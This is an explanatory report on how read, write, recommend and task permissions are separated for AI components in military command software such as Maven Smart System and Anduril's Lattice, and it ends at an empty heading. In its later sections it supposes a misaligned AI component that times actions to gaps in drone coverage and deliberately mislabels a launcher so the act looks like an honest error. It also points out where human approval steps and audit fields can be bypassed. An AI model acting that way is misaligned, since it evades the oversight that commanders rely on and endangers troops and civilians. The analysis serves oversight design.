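# Read, recommend and task permissions for AI in all-domain military command software

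## What is all-domain command software, and who may give orders through it?

A military headquarters uses all-domain command software to gather reports from its sensors, display them on a shared map and send instructions to the units that will act. "All-domain" means that the software covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace together. Armed forces have traditionally run each domain through its own headquarters and computers. The software now includes AI components, meaning any parts that rely on AI, such as an image detector that finds vehicles in drone video, an optimizer that matches weapons to targets, or a language model that answers an officer's questions.

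The United States calls its effort Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" refers to the US services working together, and "combined" to work with allies. The Pentagon wants this capability, but no single program delivers it. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes CJADC2 as a concept for connecting selected US assets across the five domains. The Pentagon began the effort in 2019. Six years later, GAO found that the services were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation, with no common framework to guide spending or measure progress. It also found that classification rules were so strict that commands struggled to share data. GAO still lists all three of its recommendations as open. In August 2026, reporters asked a Pentagon official how far integration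 had come across the commands and got no direct answer, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

### One data layer in place of many screens

Each military function used to have its own system. *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) gives artillery and other fires, logistics, and airspace management as examples. Many sensors also stored their data in formats that other systems could not read. An analyst who needed information from another system read it off one screen and typed it into the next, which GAO calls "swivel chair" analysis. Cameron Stanley heads the Pentagon's AI office, known until this fall as the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee, he recalled analysts turning between eight disconnected screens.

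According to Lawfare, a national security publication, analysts early in the campaign against al-Qaeda kept the names of targets in Excel tables and drew the links between people in PowerPoint. When US forces in Afghanistan began using data software from the company Palantir in 2011, the combined records showed that troops had raided one location at least 20 times.

The newer design splits the software into a data layer and the applications that run on top of it. The data layer is a shared store in common formats, where a tank, a supply convoy or a hospital has one record that many programs can use. Each application is built for a particular job. Together, the data layer and applications produce the fused picture, a shared, continuously updated display that draws on many data sources to show friendly, enemy and civilian objects. A new sensor or weapon needs one connection to the data layer,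 whereas the older design required a separate link to every system that might use its data.

Advocates claim large savings in labor. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time just assembling data, but the figure is rough and he championed the replacement. Exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024 provide better evidence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, quotes an assessment which found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 staff, though this compares an exercise with a war.

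The change also affects who can do what. When the artillery and supply systems ran on separate machines, a clerk with a login to one could not use the other. On a shared data layer, that separation exists only while the software enforces it for each account and each program.

### The Maven Smart System and NGC2

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the US military's main AI-enabled command and targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests. Palantir took over as the main industry partner and built MSS on its own commercial software. The name "Maven" also covers other work, including the image detectors that feed MSS.

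Users of MSS see a digital map. They can switch layers of data on and off, click on an object to see what the sensors have collected about it, and open a live drone feed in which a yellow box surrounds anything a detector has flagged. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Besides intelligence, the data include troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. Marines now file their routine situation reports through an MSS application, so users also supply some of the data.

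MSS also includes language-model tools. One lets staff ask questions about documents they upload, and another lets them set up agents, which are AI components that carry out multi-step work by calling software tools. Anthropic's model Claude powered these features into 2026. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon prepared to move all classified AI work to other companies' models by October, DefenseScoop reported.

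Use of MSS has grown quickly. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number of users therefore doubled roughly every seven months, a little slower than the six months Palantir claims. Mazol attributed much of the recent growth to the war with Iran, in which US forces used MSS to speed up their targeting. By March 2026, every combatant command, the top tier of US operational headquarters, used the platform (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). The Coast Guard is now pursuing it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). NATO has its own version, on its own servers, which reached full operational capability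 on June 22, 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

The number of users shows little about what each of them may do. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the Army is developing an eight-hour course for soldiers who will operate MSS and a separate course for staff who build tools on it with little or no code. Someone who builds a tool for a whole headquarters has a different kind of influence from someone who reads the map.

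The platform's formal status is unclear. In a memo of March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make MSS a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, which brings steadier funding. Feinberg also promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Palantir had said in 2024 that Maven, the wider program, became a program of record in 2023 under the agency that handles satellite imagery. Two months after Feinberg's deadline, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, still referred to his directive and reported no completed transition. Pentagon spokespersons would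 not confirm who was running the MSS program. By then, the office responsible had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order to replace the term "AI" across the government.

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's new command software, meant for every level from the individual soldier to the corps. Anduril leads work on NGC2's common data layer under a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*), and nine other companies are building applications for it (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Two divisions tested prototypes from September 2025 to July 2026, and the Army then declared NGC2 ready for wider fielding, starting with I Corps in the Pacific. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division ran the largest test,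 called it "functional but not optimized." His soldiers cooled overheating hardware with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and some of their new drones had no connection to NGC2. The head of the fielding effort said the pace of the rollout now depends on funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

### From detection to damage assessment

US joint doctrine, the common rulebook of the services, sets out a six-phase cycle for planned attacks: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of which weapons could do the job, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. For targets that turn up at short notice, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), in the manual *Joint Targeting*, set out a faster sequence within the execution phase: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO (2016) uses nearly the same list but adds a step called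 "exploit" before the assessment.

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher on a road. In the find step, an image detector spots the launcher in the video and draws a box around it. With a few clicks, the user turns the box into a "detection," a record that the software can pass along a workflow. Language models can also help here, and Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, has described how they look for patterns over time in thousands of these detections.

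To fix the target, the staff must establish what it is and exactly where it is. Fusion software matches the drone's detection with other evidence about the same spot, such as radar returns or intercepted signals, and an analyst confirms or corrects the detector's label. In a reservation to the NATO doctrine, Italy holds that positive identification belongs at this step when the target has appeared at short notice. An error missed here stays in the record that every later step uses.

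Tracking means keeping the launcher in view as it moves. One of Project Maven's earliest aims was to build software that follows an object through video. When the launcher drives out of one drone's view, another sensor has to pick it up, and somebody needs the authority to redirect that sensor.

In the target step, the staff choose how to attack. This includes weapon-target pairing, which means choosing which available weapon should attack which target. MSS has a recommendation algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for the strike, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A language model may draft alternative courses of action. Someone with the right to approve the attack must do so before anything leaves the headquarters. An approval step is a point where the software waits for a person to confirm before it continues.

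The engage step begins when the order goes out. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of MSS, AI prepares the strike and a person orders it from the same screen that showed the detection. The staff no longer carry the target by hand through eight or nine systems. Stanley, who presented one of the demonstrations in March 2026, called this "revolutionary." A former senior defense official complained to DefenseScoop that viewers had come away mistakenly thinking that AI was running the war with Iran.

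The last step is assessment. The staff watch the result through drone and satellite feeds, and image detectors can again help to pick out what is left. If the launcher survived, it goes back into the queue. If the software records it as destroyed, it comes off the target list, so a mistaken assessment can affect the next decision as much as a false detection can.

### Two meanings of authority

The person who orders the strike in that example needs both command authority, which is the legal right to give orders to forces, and a working account with the right settings. Military writing often uses "authority" for both.

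Command authority in the United States runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders. A combatant commander may not delegate full authority over assigned forces, as Wikipedia's *Combatant command* summarizes, but can delegate narrower forms. Operational control is the right to employ forces, assign them tasks and set their objectives. Officers often get its limits wrong. The U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON* criticizes commanders who used it to break up units attached to them, which joint doctrine does not allow. Tactical control is narrower still. *Joint Staff Organization*, an old Army course text whose definition still matches doctrine in substance, describes it as detailed and usually local direction of movements for an assigned task, without authority over the unit's organization, administration or supply. For example, an officer with tactical control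 of an artillery battery can move it to a particular hill but cannot split it up.

Doctrine treats engagement authority, the power to approve an attack, separately from control of a unit. It belongs to the joint force commander, who may delegate it to a subordinate. The Joint Targeting School's student guide, published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, makes the commander's decision a separate phase between the analysis of weapons and mission planning. A commander can therefore let a subordinate position the guns but reserve the decision to fire on certain targets.

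Sensors have their own rules because there are never enough of them. Collection management authority is the right to prioritize requests for information and to set guidance for what the sensors should look at. The officer may have full control of the guns that would fire on the launcher but no right to divert a second drone from another unit's task to watch the road.

A software permission is a setting, made by an administrator, that determines what a program will accept from an account or another program. Four kinds matter for AI components. Read permission lets a component query and display the fused picture without changing it. Picture-writing permission lets it add, relabel or remove objects in the picture. Recommend permission lets it present a ranked target, a weapon pairing or a plan to a person who decides. Task permission lets it send an instruction that a sensor, platform or weapon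 unit receives as an order.

In the Marine Corps, a person can hold either command authority or software permission without the other. Until October 2026, the Corps's MSS license covered only certain commands, and only on the military's secret network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It did not cover Marine Forces Reserve (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). A lieutenant colonel commanding a reserve battalion had the legal right to give it orders but could not get an account under that license. The new license opened accounts to personnel "at any echelon," including the reserves, on any network they are already allowed to use. A lance corporal in the same battalion can now have an account, but it does not give them any new right to order a strike.

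Command authority belongs to people, and an AI component can hold only the software permission. When a component sends an instruction, it uses a permission that somebody granted, and a commander remains answerable for the result. The component can still have a lot of effective authority, which is the power to change how forces act, whoever holds the legal right to command them. For example, an image detector that cannot send orders may exercise some effective authority if it labels a bus as a missile launcher and the staff act on the label.

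## What separates reading, recommending and tasking in the software?

An image detector can mislabel a bus on the shared map only if an administrator has given it permission to write to the map. Two suppliers of US command software explain publicly how their products separate such permissions. Palantir, which built MSS, documents its commercial data platform, Foundry, and parts of its defense software. Anduril, which leads the work on NGC2's data layer, documents Lattice, its software for connecting sensors, drones and weapons. The US Army chose Lattice for counter-drone operations in 2025, and the software has already been used in live-fire interceptions, according to the OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025).

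These documents are for commercial customers and outside developers, and the settings inside MSS are not public. Two draft manuals suggest that MSS uses the same tools. MSS Training Hub's *TM 40L Software Engineer* describes MSS as built on Foundry and teaches engineers to run Foundry actions from outside programs. USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *TM 30 Advanced Builder* (2026) includes a lesson on designing a multi-step action with approval. Both drafts are unofficial and of uncertain origin, so they are weak evidence. The public documentation shows which distinctions the tools can make, but a headquarters may not have switched all of them on.

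### Queries and actions in Palantir's agent tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To look something up or change a record, it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding program lets it call. Palantir's *Tools* lists six types of tool for the agents that customers build on its platform, and two of them show the difference between reading data and changing it.

"Object query" lets the agent read records. Palantir calls each record an "object" and the whole set of linked records the "ontology." The person building the agent chooses which types of object it can read and which properties of each. The agent can then filter and count those objects and follow the links between them. For example, a builder could let an agent read a truck's position but hide the source that reported it.

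An "action" lets the agent edit the ontology. The builder sets each action to run either automatically or after the user confirms, so a single setting determines whether the action needs approval.

The other tools are harder to classify as reading, recommending or tasking. A "function" runs code that already exists on the platform, and the agent uses the latest version unless the builder picks a particular one. A programmer who updates the function can therefore change what the agent does without opening the agent's settings. A "command" operates another Palantir application on the user's behalf, for example by moving a map or drawing a shape on it. According to Palantir's *Use commands as tools in AIP Agent Studio*, the user approves or rejects commands unless the builder allows them to run automatically. Of the last two tools, one updates a variable in the application and the other pauses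 the agent to ask the user for clarification.

Builders also choose between two modes for how the model calls its tools. The faster mode lets an agent make several calls at once, including actions, but does not support commands or the tool that makes the agent stop and request clarification.

### Who may apply an action?

Requiring confirmation does little good if the wrong person can confirm. Palantir's *Permissions* describes two main checks. The user must be able to view the objects that the action will edit, and must meet the action's submission criteria, which are conditions that the builder attaches to it.

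Palantir's *Submission criteria* gives the example of an airline that wants to control who can change the aircraft on a flight. The builder requires that the user belong to the group of flight controllers and that the aircraft still be in operation when the user submits the change. If either condition fails, the software blocks the change and displays an error message. A headquarters could use the same method to restrict the approval of a strike to officers with engagement authority and to require fresh information about the target. Palantir's defense data model already has a place for such limits. Palantir's *Target Selection Standard* defines a maximum position error in meters and a required recency in seconds that intelligence on a type of target must meet before an engagement.

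Several actions may edit the same kind of record, and each has its own submission criteria. Strict criteria on an action called "approve target" would not help much if a second action could change the same field under looser ones.

"Read access" in Foundry also differs from the read permission defined earlier. Palantir recommends that objects accept edits only through actions. Under that setting, a user with only read access to an object can edit it if somebody has built a suitable action and the user meets its criteria. This is sensible, because the alternative requires edit rights over the whole underlying dataset, which would show users more data than they need. But an inspector who checked only an account's access to data could wrongly conclude that the account can't change anything. The inspector would also need to check the list of available actions. The person who sets up an action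 has a similar problem, because the setup screen does not display the permissions on the objects that the action affects.

### Edits that reach other systems

An action can do more than change a record. Palantir's *Side effects* describes how it can also notify users and send a webhook, which is an automatic request from one computer system to another. The outside system might be Salesforce or SAP, both common business programs, or any web server that the organization has connected, according to Palantir's *Webhooks*.

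In command software, the outside system could be what sends tasks to drones. An agent with permission to mark a target as approved could then trigger an order, even though its list of tools showed only an edit. No public document shows whether any action in MSS works this way. Palantir makes this harder by leaving webhooks off by default and requiring additional permissions to connect one.

The timing of the request also matters. A "writeback" webhook goes out before Foundry changes the record. If the request fails, Foundry leaves the record unchanged and shows the user an error. A "side effect" webhook goes out after the change, when the user may already have seen a success message. If it fails, the user gets no notice, and the shared picture could show an order that no unit had received. Writeback webhooks reduce that risk, but the outside system may accept the request and Foundry may then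 fail to save the change. In that case, a unit could be acting on an order that is missing from the headquarters' records.

### Targets, proposals and engagements

Palantir's targeting application separates reading from writing for outside programs that connect to it. Each program needs a "scope," a label on its credentials that limits what it can request. Palantir's *Load Target* requires a read scope, and *Create Target* requires a separate write scope. The sample request for creating a target describes a detection made by AI, with fields for the model's name, its prompts and its reasoning. The sample values are placeholders, with the same target labeled both "Building" and "Red Car."

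Each target sits in a column on a board. Palantir's *Create Target Board* lists the default columns as "identified", "prioritized", "in coordination", "in execution" and "complete". The program that creates a target also sets its column. In the sample it sets "identified", but the same field accepts the later columns. Moving a record to "in execution" does not necessarily send an order, though staff who read the board might assume that someone had sent one.

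Palantir's *Create High Priority Target List* requires the same write scope as creating a single target. A program with that scope can request a new record of a truck and also a new list of which targets matter most. A headquarters that wants a detector to create target records but not priority lists would have to rely on other access controls.

The data model separates proposals from decisions more clearly. According to Palantir's *Target*, a target can have many "proposed" solutions, or ways to produce the desired effect on it, but only one "selected" solution. Palantir's *Engagement* defines an engagement as an action to execute once the target "has been authorized." A natural form of recommend permission would let a component propose solutions but not select one. The software enforces this limit only if an administrator has denied the component the action that makes the selection.

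### Watching, publishing and tasking in Lattice

Lattice keeps a record, called an entity, for each known object. Anduril's *Entities overview* describes these records as the basis of a picture that people and machines share. An entity can represent a ship or a drone, but also a radio signal or a control zone.

Reading is the simplest operation. Anduril's *Watch entities* shows how a program can fetch one entity or open a stream that delivers changes as they happen. By default, the stream covers every entity in the environment with all its details, but the program can request less.

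Publishing data to the software changes the shared operating picture. Anduril's *Publish entities to Lattice* distinguishes assets, which are generally under friendly control, from tracks, which are objects that sensors have observed. Each track has a "disposition," such as assumed friendly, suspicious or hostile. In most cases, the asset watching the object assesses its disposition and updates the record. A track may go from suspicious to hostile as more information arrives, which doesn't order anyone to act but can make the object a candidate for attack. Lattice also stores the name of the software integration that supplied the data, so a user can trace where a label came from.

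Tasking uses a separate function. According to Anduril's *CreateTask*, the calling program supplies an author, the task's details and the agent that should carry it out. Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, an older page, lists 19 types of task. "GimbalPoint" turns a camera, and "Loiter" and "Transit" move an aircraft or other vehicle. "Strike" has fields for the payloads, the desired time of impact and the approach bearing. The same function creates all of them, so an administrator who wants an AI component to turn cameras but never launch attacks has to restrict the types of task it can create as well as its access to the function.

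Reading, recommending and tasking are separate functions in the software, but one set of credentials may cover them all. Anduril's sample programs for watching, publishing and tasking all log in with the same kind of token. These samples are meant to help developers get started, and an operational network would presumably use narrower credentials.

### A Lattice task from creation to completion

In most cases, a person uses the screen to create a task that sends a drone to investigate a location, as Anduril's *Integrate an agent* describes. The operator picks the drone, chooses the type of task and sets the objective. Lattice calls the function that creates the task only after the operator presses "Execute Task."

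A program can call the tasking function directly. Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* includes sample code that names a software service as the task's author, then creates and routes the task without requiring a person to press a button. The approval step in the ordinary workflow is therefore part of the user interface, so anyone who connects an AI component directly to the tasking function has to build another approval step if they want one.

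Lattice records who or what created a task in a field called created_by. Anduril's *Task* says this field never changes after the task is created. It can identify a user, team or system, as well as the person or system on whose behalf the creator acted. Docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.0*, a code library for Lattice, defines the creator as an entity that "has authority over this Task," though this means authority only in the software sense.

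The calling program fills in the task's author. In one of Anduril's samples, the code enters a human operator's address under a comment that reads "The service creating the task." Such a record would mislead an investigator unless the network checked the stated author against the login.

The task also needs a recipient, or taskable agent, which Anduril's *Tasks overview* defines as "a service, asset, group, or human" that can accept and perform tasks. Each asset publishes a catalog of the tasks it can carry out, and Lattice will not send it anything else. A drone whose catalog contains only "VisualId" and "Investigate" cannot receive a strike task. The catalog does not restrict who may send the drone those two tasks.

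Once the task exists, its status changes as follows:

1. STATUS_SENT means that Lattice has sent the task but has no receipt yet. (Anduril's pages disagree here: Anduril's *Create a task* gives the first status as STATUS_CREATED.)
2. STATUS_MACHINE_RECEIPT means that some system at the receiving end has responded.
3. STATUS_ACK means that the system responsible for carrying out the task has acknowledged it.
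4. STATUS_WILCO, from the radio shorthand for "will comply," means that the recipient intends to carry it out.
5. STATUS_EXECUTING means that the work has begun.
6. STATUS_DONE_OK or STATUS_DONE_NOT_OK closes the task, and nobody can update it afterward.

None of these statuses records a human approval. The recipient can skip some of them, as in Anduril's sample, which goes straight from "sent" to "executing." The recipient can also reject the task, for example because the request is beyond the drone's capabilities.

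An operator can cancel a task immediately if Lattice has not yet sent it. After that, according to Anduril's *Operate on tasks*, Lattice passes the cancellation request to the recipient, which accepts or rejects it. In the sample code, a drone that is already working on the task rejects the request and continues. An operator who notices a mistake a few seconds late may therefore need another way to stop the drone.

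The sender uses the same function to task an artillery crew or a drone, but whether a person receives the task makes a large difference. In an artillery crew, a soldier reads the task before anyone fires and may question it. A drone's software sends the "will comply" message after running whatever checks its developers wrote.

### From three tiers to five settings

The tools described above divide reading, recommending and tasking into five settings. A component may be allowed to read the fused picture, write to it, make recommendations, send orders after a confirmation, or send orders without one. Lattice's functions and Palantir's scopes both separate reading from writing.

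| Setting | What the component can change | Who must act next |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Nothing in the fused picture | A person or program that uses the answer |
| Write to the picture | The objects and labels that other users see | A person or program that relies on the picture |
| Recommend | The targets, pairings or plans in front of a decision-maker | A person who chooses, then somebody who issues the order |
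| Task after confirmation | The content of an order, which the software holds until a person confirms | The person who confirms, then the recipient |
| Task automatically | The orders that sensors, platforms or weapon units receive | Only the recipient |

Recommending and tasking after confirmation are easy to confuse because a person gives approval in both. When a component can only recommend, someone else still has to turn the chosen option into an order. When it can task after confirmation, the component has already written the order, and confirming sends it.

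Each kind of action has its own setting. A headquarters could let one component turn cameras automatically, move drones after a person confirms and only recommend strikes. Calling that component "human-approved" would be accurate for the drones but wrong for the cameras.

### One truck under each setting

Suppose that a drone films a truck parked under trees beside a river crossing, and that its record is already in the fused picture.

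With read permission, the component can answer an analyst who asks which vehicles have stopped near the crossing since midnight. It finds the truck and reports its position without changing the truck's record. If the analyst ignores the answer, nothing else happens.

With permission to write to the shared picture, the component can label the truck "suspicious." When a radio intercept arrives from the same spot, the component changes the label to "hostile," and the symbol changes on the map of everyone who shares the picture. A logistics officer sees the new symbol and sends a supply convoy by another road. The component has changed how friendly forces move without recommending anything or sending an order.

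With recommend permission, the AI can offer and rank three options: a closer look by a second drone, an artillery strike, or an attack by an aircraft already in the area. The officer on duty may choose one or reject them all. If the officer chooses artillery, the staff still have to prepare the fire mission, and the sergeant who enters the coordinates has another chance to notice the farmhouse next to the trees.

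A component that can task after confirmation also prepares the order. For the closer look, it fills in an "Investigate" task with the truck as the objective and the second drone as the recipient. For an attack, it fills in a "Strike" task with the payload, the time of impact and the direction of approach. The officer sees the finished form and confirms every field with one click, including any the officer did not read.

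When the component can task automatically, it creates the task itself. The second drone, which another unit may have needed, turns toward the truck, and the officer finds out when the status on the screen changes to "executing." If an armed drone receives a strike order this way, no person has to act between the detection and the attack, unless the drone's own software or crew adds a step. If the order goes to an artillery battery, the crew still has to load and fire.

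### The four stages of automation

Researchers drew a similar division long before command software contained language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Its four stages are acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

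The later stages match the permissions fairly well. Recommend permission lets a component help select an action, and task permission lets it help carry one out. Components that wait for confirmation and components that don't both belong to the fourth stage, but at different levels of automation. The person's job changes with the level, from writing an order to checking one. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity." Experiments are needed to measure how well people do the new job.

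The match is weaker at the earlier stages. Summarizing 10,000 reports for one analyst and relabeling a truck for a whole division are both automated analysis, but the first needs only read permission, while the second changes what everyone else sees. The four stages classify work by kind and don't separate these two cases, so changing the shared picture needs its own permission setting.

Cameras are another mismatch between the model and the software. Pointing one at a truck belongs to the model's first stage, acquiring information, but in Lattice it is a task, created with the same function as a strike. It may also take a drone away from another unit. An administrator who decided that a component could safely automate the first two stages would still have to decide whether to let it move the drone.

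## What can a component do if it only sees the fused picture?

A component that could only read the fused picture would still learn a lot about the forces in it. According to CSIS, MSS shows the locations, capabilities and constraints of friendly units. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is now adding data on readiness and budgets. Officials also learned from the war with Iran that they needed a better way to plan operations around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. An enemy who could read that picture might wait for the week when a key missile was due to run short.

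If each record in the fused picture includes its source and the time of the last observation, a component can also work out which roads a drone watches and how long each stretch goes unobserved. A component that followed a target board for a month could estimate which targets a commander tends to reject and how long approval usually takes.

### Information needs a channel

An AI whose aims differ from its users' could use this knowledge to choose when to act. It might know when the drones will be elsewhere, or which officer approves requests fastest. But the component can't change a drone's course just by noticing a gap in the route; it needs a channel to a person or program that can act.

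US support for Ukraine in 2022 shows how simple that channel can be. By May of that year, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently using Maven to send "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. These packages often contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 267 on its busiest day. It had no command authority over Ukrainian artillery, but the packages helped Ukraine strike targets. People sent the packages and Ukrainian forces decided what to do with them, so the information mattered only because those forces trusted it.

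MSS has a software channel of this kind. Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed describes a tool for handling foreign disclosure requests and "auto-disseminating releasable products to partner networks." A component with read permission and access to that tool might influence another country's headquarters, within whatever release rules the tool enforces.

A component that only answers an analyst's questions can still influence plans, because the analyst reads the answers. If it leaves an enemy battery off a list, the analyst may plan as if the battery did not exist. To judge what a read-only component can do, an inspector needs to know who receives its output and what they do with it.

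### How Maven's detectors write to the map

Many of the components that build the fused picture also write to it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the military, runs NGA Maven, the image detectors that feed MSS. The agency also sends the detections to several other platforms, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

MSS draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Analysts review the labels inside MSS, so a label can appear on the screen before anyone has checked it. Public accounts do not make clear whether other users can tell a checked label from an unchecked one, or whether the software excludes unchecked labels from its target rankings.

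The volume of detections makes careful checking difficult. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) that the agency received "millions" of detections a day. Two million a day would be about 23 every second. He added that NGA used AI to help sift through them, so one AI component can influence which of another component's labels an analyst sees.

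Some images may never reach a person. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. If a detector finds nothing in an image, there may be nobody free to check whether it missed something.

In a quote Kraus takes from Manson's book, one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The labels may have been correct, so the quote doesn't prove that the officer was careless. But a log of those clicks would look the same whether the officer had studied each image or barely glanced at it.

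In Maven's first deployments, in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, and special operators disconnected the software for a time. Yet during one raid, a detector found someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. The technology has since improved. NGA lists matching or exceeding human accuracy among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no figures.

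Detections also reach soldiers outside headquarters. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER that lets units train a new detector in hours or days instead of the months it once took. The system displays results on handheld devices carried by troops down to platoon members. A platoon can therefore change its route because of a label that no one at headquarters has seen.

Software is also starting to draw the underlying map. NGA's automated tools can produce a map in 20 minutes, a job that Whitworth said used to take about two months. In March 2026, the agency asked companies for systems that automatically extract landscape features from imagery, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI*. If such a system left out a bridge, every convoy planner using the map would miss that possible crossing.

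### Intelligence that "no human hands" touch

NGA also sends out some intelligence products without a person handling them. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Whitworth announced this at a conference in June 2025. The agency had begun labeling such products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth called them "100 percent machine-generated" and said that combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president needed to know this so that they could ask questions.

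Some later accounts give the wrong date. Tom's Hardware wrote in March 2026 that Maven would begin to transmit this intelligence by June 2026. The error may come from a September 2025 article by Michael Hirsh in Politico Magazine, which Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) reposted. Hirsh wrote that "in June" Whitworth had announced that Maven "will begin" to send such products. The announcement was in June 2025, when the products were already in circulation. Jamison's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* (2025) described the practice as routine that month.

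The products' contents are less clear. NGA would not release the template or the full wording of its disclosures. Whitworth said the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine analyzed the image or only distributed the product. Some labeled products may therefore involve much less automation than "no human hands" suggests.

According to Hirsh, Whitworth wanted to use the technology "for everything, not just targeting." But he told the June conference that a person might need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and navigation safety. It is unclear from his remarks whether a fully automated product has ever gone into a target file without review.

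The warning label helps someone who opens the original product. If software copies a vehicle from that product onto the shared map, it has to copy the label too, or a user will see an ordinary symbol.

NGA's new director, Lt. Gen. Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that the agency was finalizing a framework for its use of AI. She promised that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most," according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Someone still has to judge in advance which decisions those are, and labeling a single truck on a quiet road may not seem like one of them.

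### Reports and summaries

Commanders usually read reports rather than individual detections, and AI now helps compile the reports too. ODIN, the MSS application for Marines' situation reports, has been mandatory for all Marine units since July 7, 2026, according to *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026). Marines enter structured data instead of written accounts, and AI tools combine the entries into a dashboard for commanders.

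The Marine Corps expects this to save time and give commanders nearly real-time information. Standard entries are also easier to compare across units. But a lieutenant who once would have written that the villagers had suddenly stopped using a road may find no field for it. The component that combines the entries also affects what a commander notices first, even though it has no permission to recommend anything.

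Language models can also interpret the detections. Bill Vass, chief technology officer of the contractor Booz Allen, expected newer versions of Maven to judge whether a platoon of enemy tanks was carrying out a flanking maneuver, according to Kritik Bakis. They could also recommend countermoves. An administrator could block the recommendations and still allow the summaries, but a commander who reads that the tanks are "flanking" may move the reserves anyway.

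ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that NGA's analysts increasingly rely on AI agents to identify objects and flag unusual activity, leaving people to interpret the results. The analysts can interpret only what reaches them. Bredenkamp (2026) told a House subcommittee that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, so people will probably see a shrinking share of it first-hand.

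### One mislabeled launcher

Suppose a headquarters wants to fly supplies to a unit cut off north of a river. An enemy air-defense launcher is parked in a farmyard, half covered by netting. The image detector labels it "cargo truck."

The air-defense launcher is labeled as a lone cargo truck, so the software that ranks targets puts it near the bottom of its list instead of near the top. The missile best suited to destroying the launcher goes to a fuel depot. The map shows no air defenses, so a planning tool routes the helicopters directly over the farm. The officer in charge of the only spare drone has no reason to watch a cargo truck and sends the drone east, so no new image arrives to correct the label. The morning summary reports no known air defenses north of the river, and the commander approves the flight.

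Every component after the detector worked as designed. The detector never recommended a target or gave an order, and its log would contain one wrong label among thousands. A misaligned detector could cause the same outcome on purpose, and investigators would struggle to tell this from an ordinary mistake.

If the detector had missed the launcher completely, the error would be even harder to find. The "cargo truck" label at least puts a box on the farmyard that an analyst might click on and question.

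Agents can pass such errors along quickly. CSIS describes an example from Palantir in which MSS passed detections from drone sensors to an AI agent, which then suggested next steps. Unless someone checks the detections before the agent uses them, the first person to review the work may see only the suggestion.

### What could catch the mistake?

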